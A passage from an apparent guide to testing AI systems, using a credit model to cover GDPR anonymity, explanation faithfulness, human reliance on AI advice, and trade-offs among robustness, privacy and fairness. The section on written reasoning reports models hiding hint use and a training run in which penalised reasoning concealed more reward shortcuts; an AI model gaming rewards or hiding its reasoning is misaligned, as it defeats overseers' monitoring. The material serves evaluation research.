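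Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, it matters whether a model itself contains personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps countries apply the law consistently, to address this. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), developers can't assume that a model is anonymous just because it stores parameters instead of records. Regulators have to decide case by case.

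For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data went into training. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand stronger attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. Some models can't qualify as anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

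The EDPB sets no numerical threshold. It lists attacks that developers could test against, including membership inference, attribute inference and the reproduction of training data, but says that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also expects developers to document who ran the tests, when and how thoroughly. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability.

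If running a model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The law still covers any personal data the system collects from its users, so a chatbot built on an anonymous model could break the law by disclosing a customer's file. A model that isn't anonymous may still be lawful, but the organisation needs a legal basis for using the data.

An average attack accuracy of 50.45% would be a poor defence for the credit model, because the EDPB's test applies to every individual and the laboratory correctly identified 100 borrowers with only ten false alarms. The lender could reply that the laboratory used 256 comparison models, thousands of similar records and knowledge of who had repaid, and that an outsider is unlikely to have all of these. The regulator must judge whether that makes the attack unlikely enough, so the laboratory should list everything it used and repeat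 the attack with only what an outsider could plausibly obtain.

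## Testing whether explanations are true and useful

When the lender refuses someone, its letter gives a reason, such as "low income". A laboratory testing interpretability has to check whether low income really drove the refusal (faithfulness) and whether the reason helps anyone, such as the applicant or the loan officer who can overrule the model. A list of 40 weighted factors might be faithful but useless. An applicant who believed a clear, convincing but false reason could spend a year looking for better-paid work when the real obstacle was an old debt.

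Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The lender's letter names the factor with the largest number.

### Changing the factor that the explanation names

If low income drove a refusal, changing the income should change the model's score. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting weather models, explains that in this "deletion test", removing the highest-ranked inputs first should change the output more, and sooner, than removing inputs in any other order.

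For the credit model, the score is the estimated chance of repaying, from 0 to 1. The laboratory runs the test as follows:

1. Take 200 refusals and generate an explanation for each.
2. Replace the factor named as most important with the value from another applicant, and leave everything else alone.
3. Record how far the score moves.
4. Restore the original value, do the same to a factor picked at random, and compare the two movements.

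Replacing the factor named in the explanation changes the score by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.06 for a random factor. If the explanations were unrelated to the model, both figures would be about 0.06, so the difference is good evidence that the explanations reflect something the model uses.

Judging whether 0.21 is good enough is harder. If the laboratory tried every factor in turn and found that the most influential one moved the score by 0.22 on average, the explanations would be close to perfect. If that factor moved the score by 0.50, the explanations would often be naming minor factors. When a model relies a little on each of 30 factors, the score would move only slightly even if the explanations were perfect. The result also depends on which replacement values the laboratory uses. There is no natural pass mark, so the report should give both figures and describe the method.

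The average can also hide failures. If the score moved by 0.30 in 140 refusals and not at all in the other 60, the average would still be 0.21, but 60 people would have received a false reason. The laboratory should also report how often the named factor moved the score less than the random one.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found this kind of variation in 30 series of sales data. Hiding data in the order given by the explanations damaged the forecasts much faster than hiding it in random order. The researchers also ran an insertion test, which starts with everything hidden and reveals the most important data first. The explanations' average advantage over random order was larger in this test, but it varied so much between series that the statistical evidence was weaker.

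Well-known explanation methods don't always rank factors better than a random ordering. One of them, SHAP, averages a factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP and another method, MAPLE, had worse average insertion scores than a random ranking.

### Unnatural inputs and duplicate information

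Replacing one factor can create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years at the same employer. The score may then change because the input is strange, even if the factor didn't matter. Blacking out part of a photograph causes the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the value used to replace the removed parts of the input.

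Insertion tests can also mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a classifier can be highly confident when given a black image with no content. High confidence after a tester reveals a few pixels is therefore weak evidence that the model normally relies on those pixels.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempted repairs. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with features missing, so that gaps are no longer unusual, but the tester then measures a different model from the one the client will use. ROAD fills the gaps with plausible values. Its developers also showed that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer, as a bird-shaped hole in a photograph would. For the credit model, a simple repair is to take replacement values from applicants who are similar in other ways.

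Duplicate information causes the opposite error. If the form asks for both monthly and annual income, changing one leaves the other in place, and the score may hardly move even though income decided the case. The laboratory should change such fields together.

### Randomising the model

A faithful explanation should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The first test replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checks whether the maps change. The second trains a new network on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

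Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Two others, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. With some methods, the map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although its numerical values had changed substantially.

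But the results depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backprop passed. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation could change when the model changes and be wrong both before and after.

### Planting a known cause

The two-object images also allow a more direct test, because the researchers know which object the map should highlight. The laboratory could test the credit model's explanations in a similar way by adding a meaningless branch code to the training records, marking everyone with code 7 as a defaulter and training a copy of the model on the altered records. It would first change the code on some applications to confirm that the copy had learned the rule. Then it would count how often the explanations for code 7 refusals gave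 the branch code as the reason, rather than something plausible but wrong, such as low income.

This test provides a known right answer, but only for the copy. A method that finds one strong, simple cause might still miss a subtler one in the real model, such as debt that matters only for people who have recently changed jobs. Like a poisoning test, this one requires the training data and software.

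### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. One method may be wrong, or the methods may be measuring different things. Suppose a loan applicant has such large debts that owing slightly less would make no difference. A gradient method, which measures the effect of tiny changes, would give debt no importance. A method that compares the applicant with an average one would identify debt as the main reason. Both calculations could be correct, but the second would be more helpful in a refusal letter.

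The tests of faithfulness can also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when the tester removes the top features, and sufficiency is how much it drops when the tester keeps only those features. If an applicant has two bad debts and either is enough for a refusal, removing one doesn't change the result, so that debt looks unimportant on comprehensiveness. It looks decisive on sufficiency, because keeping only that debt still produces a refusal.

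*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports a comparison of two methods on about 1,480 inputs. Two metrics favoured one method, three favoured the other and four detected no difference.

As with fairness metrics, the laboratory should fix its choice of explanation method before testing, or a client could pick whichever method never shows an embarrassing factor. It should also report how often a second method gives the same top factor.

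### Testing explanations on people

To find out whether explanations are useful, the laboratory has to test them on people, preferably those who will use the system. It could give the lender's loan officers three kinds of task:

- **Predict the model's output.** Officers study some past decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict the model's decisions on new applications. The new cases must come without explanations, because "refused because of low income" would give away the answer.
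- **Spot its errors.** Officers review a mixture of right and wrong decisions. The laboratory counts how many wrong ones they catch and how many right ones they reject. Only 8% of the credit model's decisions are wrong, so a random set of 50 would contain about four. The laboratory can add more, but officers may then become more suspicious than they would be at work.
- **Make better decisions.** Officers make the final decision, some with only the model's answer and others with an explanation too. The laboratory compares their accuracy with each other's and with the model's own 92%.

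Testers can also use false explanations to see whether people pay attention to the content. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly shuffled the explanations that accompanied an AI's recommended insulin doses in ten cases. If real and shuffled explanations influenced clinicians equally, the content of the explanations would be having no effect.

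Accuracy alone can't show how people use the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). An explanation that makes people accept all the advice reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

### An experiment with used cars

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Three experts had independently set the right answers. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the full pool of cars so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them.

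Half the participants got a written explanation with the advice. Half of those who got an explanation, and half of those who didn't, also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This produced four groups of 60 people. The table splits the same participants in two ways.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
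| No written explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. Participants who saw them overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. The separate assessments clearly increased over-reliance, with participants accepting wrong advice 64.2% of the time instead of 58.1%.

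In both cases, the main change was that people agreed with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the separate assessments would have slightly lowered their accuracy, from about 56% to 55%. Even the group that received both kinds of help made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had followed all the advice.

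Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had 320 people each make 20 predictions about strangers' incomes or students' results, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations had no detectable effect on people's accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

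Explanations have had mixed effects on doctors' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI but no explanations to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance.

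Explanations may work better when they make advice easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if checking becomes easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A loan officer can check "income of $1,900 a month" against a payslip, but can't easily check "income contributed −0.21". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more inclined to use its explanations.

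### Starting with people's questions

The University of Melbourne describes its approach to explanation as human-centred. Its researchers draw on computer science, cognitive science and social psychology to study which questions people want answered and what makes an explanation good.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist (not the Miller who wrote the paper on error bars), developed much of this approach while working at Melbourne. In a 2019 review of social science research, he argued that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. People also want a few relevant causes rather than a complete list, and they usually find causes more satisfying than statistical statements. A good explainer takes account of what the listener already knows.

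An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why. A contrastive answer might be "we would have approved you if your debts had been $2,000 lower". The laboratory can check this by resubmitting the application with that change. It should also check that the applicant could make the change, because "if you had been six years younger" might be true but doesn't help. Detailed answers can also leak private information.

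In 2023 Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This might reduce over-reliance, but a laboratory would still need to test it on people. In the used-car experiment, showing participants more of the AI's assessments made them more likely to accept its errors, although, unlike with evaluative AI, they also saw an overall recommendation.

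### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out what caused the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning.

One way to test an explanation is to give the model a known reason to change its answer. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates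 of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. A laboratory that sees only the answers would miss most of these acknowledgements. The rates also depend on how the tester decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

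Hints reveal only whether a model mentions the causes that testers thought to plant. Testers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did with earlier Claude models. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have depended on that part of the reasoning.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2%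 to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A laboratory should ask whether the developer has penalised the model's reasoning, because clean-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour if it has.

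### Inspecting the model's internals

With white-box access, a laboratory can look for causes inside the model instead. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as legal terminology.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth design recovered 43% in that version and 99.9% in the simpler one, where every feature was equally common.

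The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well researchers could use the features to edit the model's knowledge. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that autoencoders often received similar interpretability scores whether the language model was trained or had only random parameters.

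High scores on these metrics are therefore poor evidence that a tool has found what drives a model's behaviour. The partly random autoencoders may still have found meaningful features, since their remaining parts could learn. A laboratory should instead test each specific claim. If a tool appears to have found a feature for an applicant's sex, the laboratory can switch that feature off, check whether the decisions change as predicted, and compare the result with the effect of switching off a random feature.

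## How improving one property can worsen another

The credit model fails its bias test, falls to 61% accuracy when would-be defaulters lie, and lets an attacker identify some of the people in its training data. Most fixes for these faults involve retraining the model, which can change its results on every other test.

### Resistance to attack and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why with an imaginary task. One strong clue gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many weak clues are each barely better than guessing, but together they are right more than 99% of the time. The attacker can make the weak clues point to the wrong answer by shifting each one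 slightly, so a model trained to resist the attack has to rely on the strong clue, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to 95%.

1. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases. To be 99% accurate, a classifier has to get at least four-fifths of those right by siding with the weak clues.
2. Suppose the attacker reverses the weak clues in a case where the strong one is right. The strong and weak clues disagree exactly as they did in step 1, so the classifier again sides with the weak ones at least four-fifths of the time. This time it is wrong.
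3. The classifier therefore survives the attack in at most a fifth of the 95% of cases where the strong clue is right, which is 19%. In the other 5%, every clue now points the wrong way.

A classifier that used only the strong clue would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. In the credit model, stated income and job are a little like the weak clues, because they are useful as long as most applicants tell the truth. A model that did not use them would be harder to manipulate but would have less information about honest applicants.

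Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 92.2% to 79.6%.

Researchers soon disagreed about whether this loss of accuracy was permanent. No amount of extra data removes it in the imaginary task, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and suggested that it might disappear with unlimited data.

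The trade-off between accuracy and robustness has not disappeared so far. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of attack. For about half of them, Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a similar design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. In October, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the trade-off as hard to handle.

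Better training methods can improve accuracy and robustness together. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, used weaker attacks on training images that were borderline for the model, along with other changes. Their method raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% under standard adversarial training to 83.7%, and accuracy under attack from 46.7% to 47.9%. Bunzel lists 93.0% ordinary accuracy for a normally trained network of the same design, so most of the loss in ordinary accuracy remained.

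The loss of accuracy was much smaller for an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), this version scored 74.8% on ordinary photographs and 60.0% under attack, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's original. But the new model was larger and learned from different data, which may have hidden some of the loss. It also scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 77.5% for the original.

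Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples. It also made gradients line up better with visible features such as edges. This could make the model easier to explain, although the researchers called these experiments exploratory.

### Privacy and accuracy for small groups

Differentially private training limits how much each record can change the model, then adds random noise. Both steps can reduce accuracy more for small groups. Suppose one training step uses 90 records from group A and 10 from group B, caps each record's influence at 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the records in each group all push the model in one direction, group A's push is 18 times the size of the noise, but group B's is twice its size. In ordinary training, the model can make larger errors on a small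 group's records, which gives each record more influence and partly makes up for the group's size. The cap removes much of that extra influence.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed, on images and text, that differential privacy can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. A model that classified faces by gender was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger with differential privacy.

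Private training can reduce a model's accuracy much more for some groups than for others. In an experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), it reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and 68 points on a class with few examples. On two datasets of personal records, which are closer to loan applications, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy.

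A group that loses accuracy can also have weaker privacy than other groups. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated ε separately for each record. Groups with lower accuracy generally had a higher ε, meaning less protection. In a set of face photographs, the average ε was 35% higher for the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy than for the one with the highest.

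How much privacy protection worsens other properties depends on the task and the method. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022), differential privacy with an ε of about 1 lowered the overall score from 0.954 to 0.932 on one dataset and from 0.894 to 0.666 on another. A 2023 survey, *SoK: Taming the Triangle*, describes evidence that PATE creates smaller gaps between groups than the usual method at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes.

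All these results predate 2025, and many come from small image classifiers. They are a good reason to check the model's accuracy for group B after private training, but they can't be used to predict how much that accuracy would fall.

### Resistance to attack and privacy

Adversarial training, which is used to make a model more robust, can weaken privacy by making it easier to infer whether someone's record was in the training data. It trains the model to give the right answer for each training record and for every small variation of it, which can give each record more influence on the model. An attacker can alter someone's record slightly and see how much the model's prediction changes. If it changes unusually little, the record was probably in the training data.

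*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six defences, and all of them increased the privacy risk. It measured an attack's advantage, which is twice the difference between its accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. On three image datasets, the advantage was up to 4.5, 2 and 3.5 times as high against defended models as against undefended ones. For example, if an attack were 55% accurate against an undefended model, an advantage 3.5 times as high would mean an accuracy of 67.5%.

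Because the study measured average accuracy, a laboratory repeating it today should also report how many members the attack finds at a very low false alarm rate. *Amulet* (2025), which introduces software for testing how defences affect other risks, still lists adversarial training as a defence that can worsen both privacy and fairness.

Another 2023 survey, *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, suggests that overfitting and memorisation underlie many of these side effects. If so, some changes should help with several problems at once. For instance, training the credit model on more data could make it more accurate on new applicants and less dependent on any one borrower's record.

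### Explanations and privacy

Explanations give outsiders more information about a model, some of which may concern its training data. This privacy risk is most obvious when an explanation cites individual cases from that data. If the lender told an applicant "we refused you because you resemble these three borrowers who defaulted", it would disclose parts of three people's records.

Numerical explanations can leak information less directly, by revealing a probability the lender meant to keep hidden. With some explanation methods, including SHAP, the factors' contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and an average score. If the average were 0.62 and the contributions added up to 0.32, anyone could add the two and learn that the model gave this applicant a 94% chance of repaying. The likelihood-ratio attack needed that figure for the borrower with an unusual job.

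The lender's letters name only the main factor, which reveals much less than the full list of contributions. To measure the difference, the laboratory can run the same membership attack three times, giving the attacker only the decision, then the decision and the main factor, and finally the full list. If the full list exposes many more borrowers, the lender could show it to loan officers and keep it out of letters.

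### Compressing a model

Developers often compress language models by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run. They may do this after a laboratory has tested the full-size version. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how two compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, affected a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The tests covered general knowledge, adversarial robustness, fairness, moral judgement and the handling of unfamiliar inputs.

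Compressing the models to 8 bits per parameter with GPTQ or AWQ largely preserved all five properties. At 4 bits, general knowledge barely changed, but adversarial robustness fell by more than 10% with GPTQ, though not with AWQ. Fairness under GPTQ also fell at 4 bits but was high again at 3, so testing only the 8-bit and 3-bit versions would have missed the drop. Some of the losses occurred because GPTQ models gave answers outside the permitted options, which the researchers counted as errors.

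A developer who tested only a model's general knowledge would have concluded that 4-bit compression was harmless. The study didn't test privacy, and newer models may respond differently.

### The aiXamine study

The studies above each cover a few properties. The aiXamine study (August 2026), by Deniz and colleagues, tested 121 language models on nine "services", using 46 tests and more than 5,000 test runs. The services are adversarial robustness, code security, fairness, hallucination, jailbreak resistance, privacy, out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar styles and typing errors), safety alignment (refusing harmful requests) and over-refusal, where a higher score means that the model answers more harmless requests. Each service score is the average of its test scores, and the overall score is the average of the nine service scores.

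The researchers then calculated how closely the scores moved together across models:

| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Hallucination and code security | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |
| Safety alignment and answering harmless requests | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
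| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Privacy and each other service, average size ignoring sign | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

The 0.13 is close to chance, since unrelated scores for 121 models would average about 0.07. A model's other results are therefore of little use for predicting its privacy score, which is a good reason to test privacy separately.

Deniz and colleagues call the conflict between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests a "safety tax". A correlation of −0.39 is fairly weak, though, with one score accounting for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Individual developers' models also show that the tax is avoidable:

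| Older and newer model | Jailbreak resistance | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini | 51.4 to 90.2 | 94.4 to 87.9 |
| Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 Fast | 47.4 to 73.2 | 94.4 to 88.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 to 98.5 | 67.2 to 82.3 |

The first two pairs fit the pattern, but the newer Claude model improved on both.

### One test behind the privacy drop

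GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. According to the study's appendix, the "GPT-5" tested was GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version, so these differences can't be attributed to the model generation alone.

Nearly all of the drop comes from one of the four privacy tests, an attempt to make the model produce email addresses from a public collection of messages from Enron, a collapsed energy company. GPT-4o averaged 96 on this test and GPT-5 mini 10. On the other three, their averages were 89.4 and 89.1.

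The low Enron score could mean that GPT-5 mini memorised more email addresses or was more willing to reveal them. But work addresses often follow a pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, so a model could also guess some. A laboratory could tell guessing from recall by asking for the addresses of invented employees. Either way, this result alone doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is worse at privacy in general.

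Privacy scores also fell by at least two points in four of the other six model families the researchers compared. They rose slightly for Grok and barely changed for Gemini, so more capable models don't always score worse on privacy.

### Changing the weights

Deniz and colleagues also recalculated the overall scores of the top 15 models using six sets of weights. One weighted all nine services equally, and the others reflected uses such as healthcare, writing code and customer service. Switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of the pairs of models on average, or about 28 of the 105 pairs. Four models came first under at least one set. GPT-4o ranked first under the research weights, which emphasise privacy, and 14th under the coding weights.

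Some of these changes in rank were between models with nearly equal scores, since only about seven points separated the top 15 under equal weights. Weaknesses in individual tests also affect the rankings. For example, without the Enron test, GPT-5 mini would probably have beaten GPT-4o even under the research weights.

The rankings were more stable at the top. When the researchers ranked all the models using 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the four models that led under equal weights came first 82% of the time. A buyer could reasonably use the overall ranking to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose a model from it.

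### Correlation and cause

The correlations don't show what will happen if a developer changes one property of its model. Adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness may be correlated because better-trained models do well on both, in which case improving one might not improve the other. Many of the 121 models are also closely related, such as different sizes of Qwen. They provide less evidence than 121 unrelated models would, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

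The study comes closest to a controlled experiment when it compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. After Llama was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its adversarial robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 and its out-of-distribution robustness from 79.4 to 10.0, while its score for answering harmless requests hardly changed. Deniz and colleagues argue that this kind of distillation makes a model overconfident, so that small changes to the input can flip its answers.

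I doubt that this is the whole explanation. The out-of-distribution test asks whether a text is positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 10 suggests that many answers were missing or in the wrong format. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), and a model that writes long reasoning might reach the limit before answering. To check, a laboratory could raise the limit and count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

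The scores also depend heavily on the datasets. Within a single jailbreak test, the average model's best and worst categories were 47 points apart, so a different mix of attacks could change the results considerably. The researchers last tested the commercial models in November and December 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The study is more useful as evidence that a single score can hide large differences than as a guide to which model to buy now.

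### Retesting after a fix

After a fix for one criterion, the laboratory needs to retest the others on the exact version that the client will use. Suppose the lender retrains the credit model with differential privacy, and the membership attack no longer works. The laboratory runs the accuracy test again on the same 2,000 applicants:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,668 of 1,800 (92.7%) | 1,650 of 1,800 (91.7%) |
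| Group B | 172 of 200 (86.0%) | 156 of 200 (78.0%) |
| Everyone | 1,840 of 2,000 (92.0%) | 1,806 of 2,000 (90.3%) |

The model still meets the 90% threshold for overall accuracy, but it now makes the wrong decision for more than one in five people in group B. A laboratory that retested only privacy and overall accuracy would report that the fix had worked.

Comparing the two versions applicant by applicant makes such a change easier to detect. The confidence intervals for group B's accuracy overlap, at about 81% to 91% before retraining and 72% to 84% after. But suppose 20 decisions in group B went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. If retraining had made no difference to accuracy, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

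The laboratory should rerun every test with the original pass marks, including the tests the model passed easily. If the lender tries several fixes, it should compare them on its own data and send only its final choice for retesting, ideally on new applicants, so that no version passes by luck.

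## Combining the results into one verdict

The laboratory has a separate result for each property of the credit model, but the lender must make a single decision about whether to use the model. The laboratory therefore needs an aggregation rule to combine the results into one verdict. Because the choice of rule can decide the verdict, the laboratory should set both the rule and the pass marks before testing.

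### Two models with the same average

Suppose the lender is also considering a rival model from another supplier, and the laboratory has run the same tests on both. The credit model is Model A and the rival is Model B; these labels are unrelated to groups A and B. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Criterion | What the score measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that are correct | 0.92 | 0.85 |
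| Stability | Share of decisions that survive a 1% change in stated income | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy under attack | Share correct when would-be defaulters lie about income and job | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio | The lower group's approval rate divided by the higher | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Privacy | 1 − ε/10 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Four of these were already shares or ratios. The privacy measure, ε, has no upper limit, so the laboratory had to invent a way to convert it to a score. The membership attack showed that ε is at least 2.3 for Model A and 3.3 for Model B. The true values could be higher, so the privacy scores are best cases.

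Both models average 0.804, yet their faults are nearly opposite. Model A is easy to manipulate and approves too few people in the smaller group. Model B makes almost twice as many mistakes and leaks more about its training data. Here is how five common rules would treat them:

| Rule | Calculation | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Multiply each score by a weight and add | Strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, at a fixed rate | Tie, with equal weights |
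| Minimum | Take the lowest score | Scores on different criteria are comparable, and only the worst matters | Model B, by 0.67 to 0.61 |
| Gates | Pass only if every gated result reaches its pass mark | Each pass mark is a real limit | Both fail |
| Gates, then a score | Average the scores of systems that pass every gate | Trade-offs are acceptable above the pass marks | Neither gets a score |
| Profile | List the results with no total | The reader can weigh them | Model A leads on three criteria, Model B on two |

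### Weights are exchange rates

For scores *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ that add up to 1, the weighted average is

*S* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*q*ₖ

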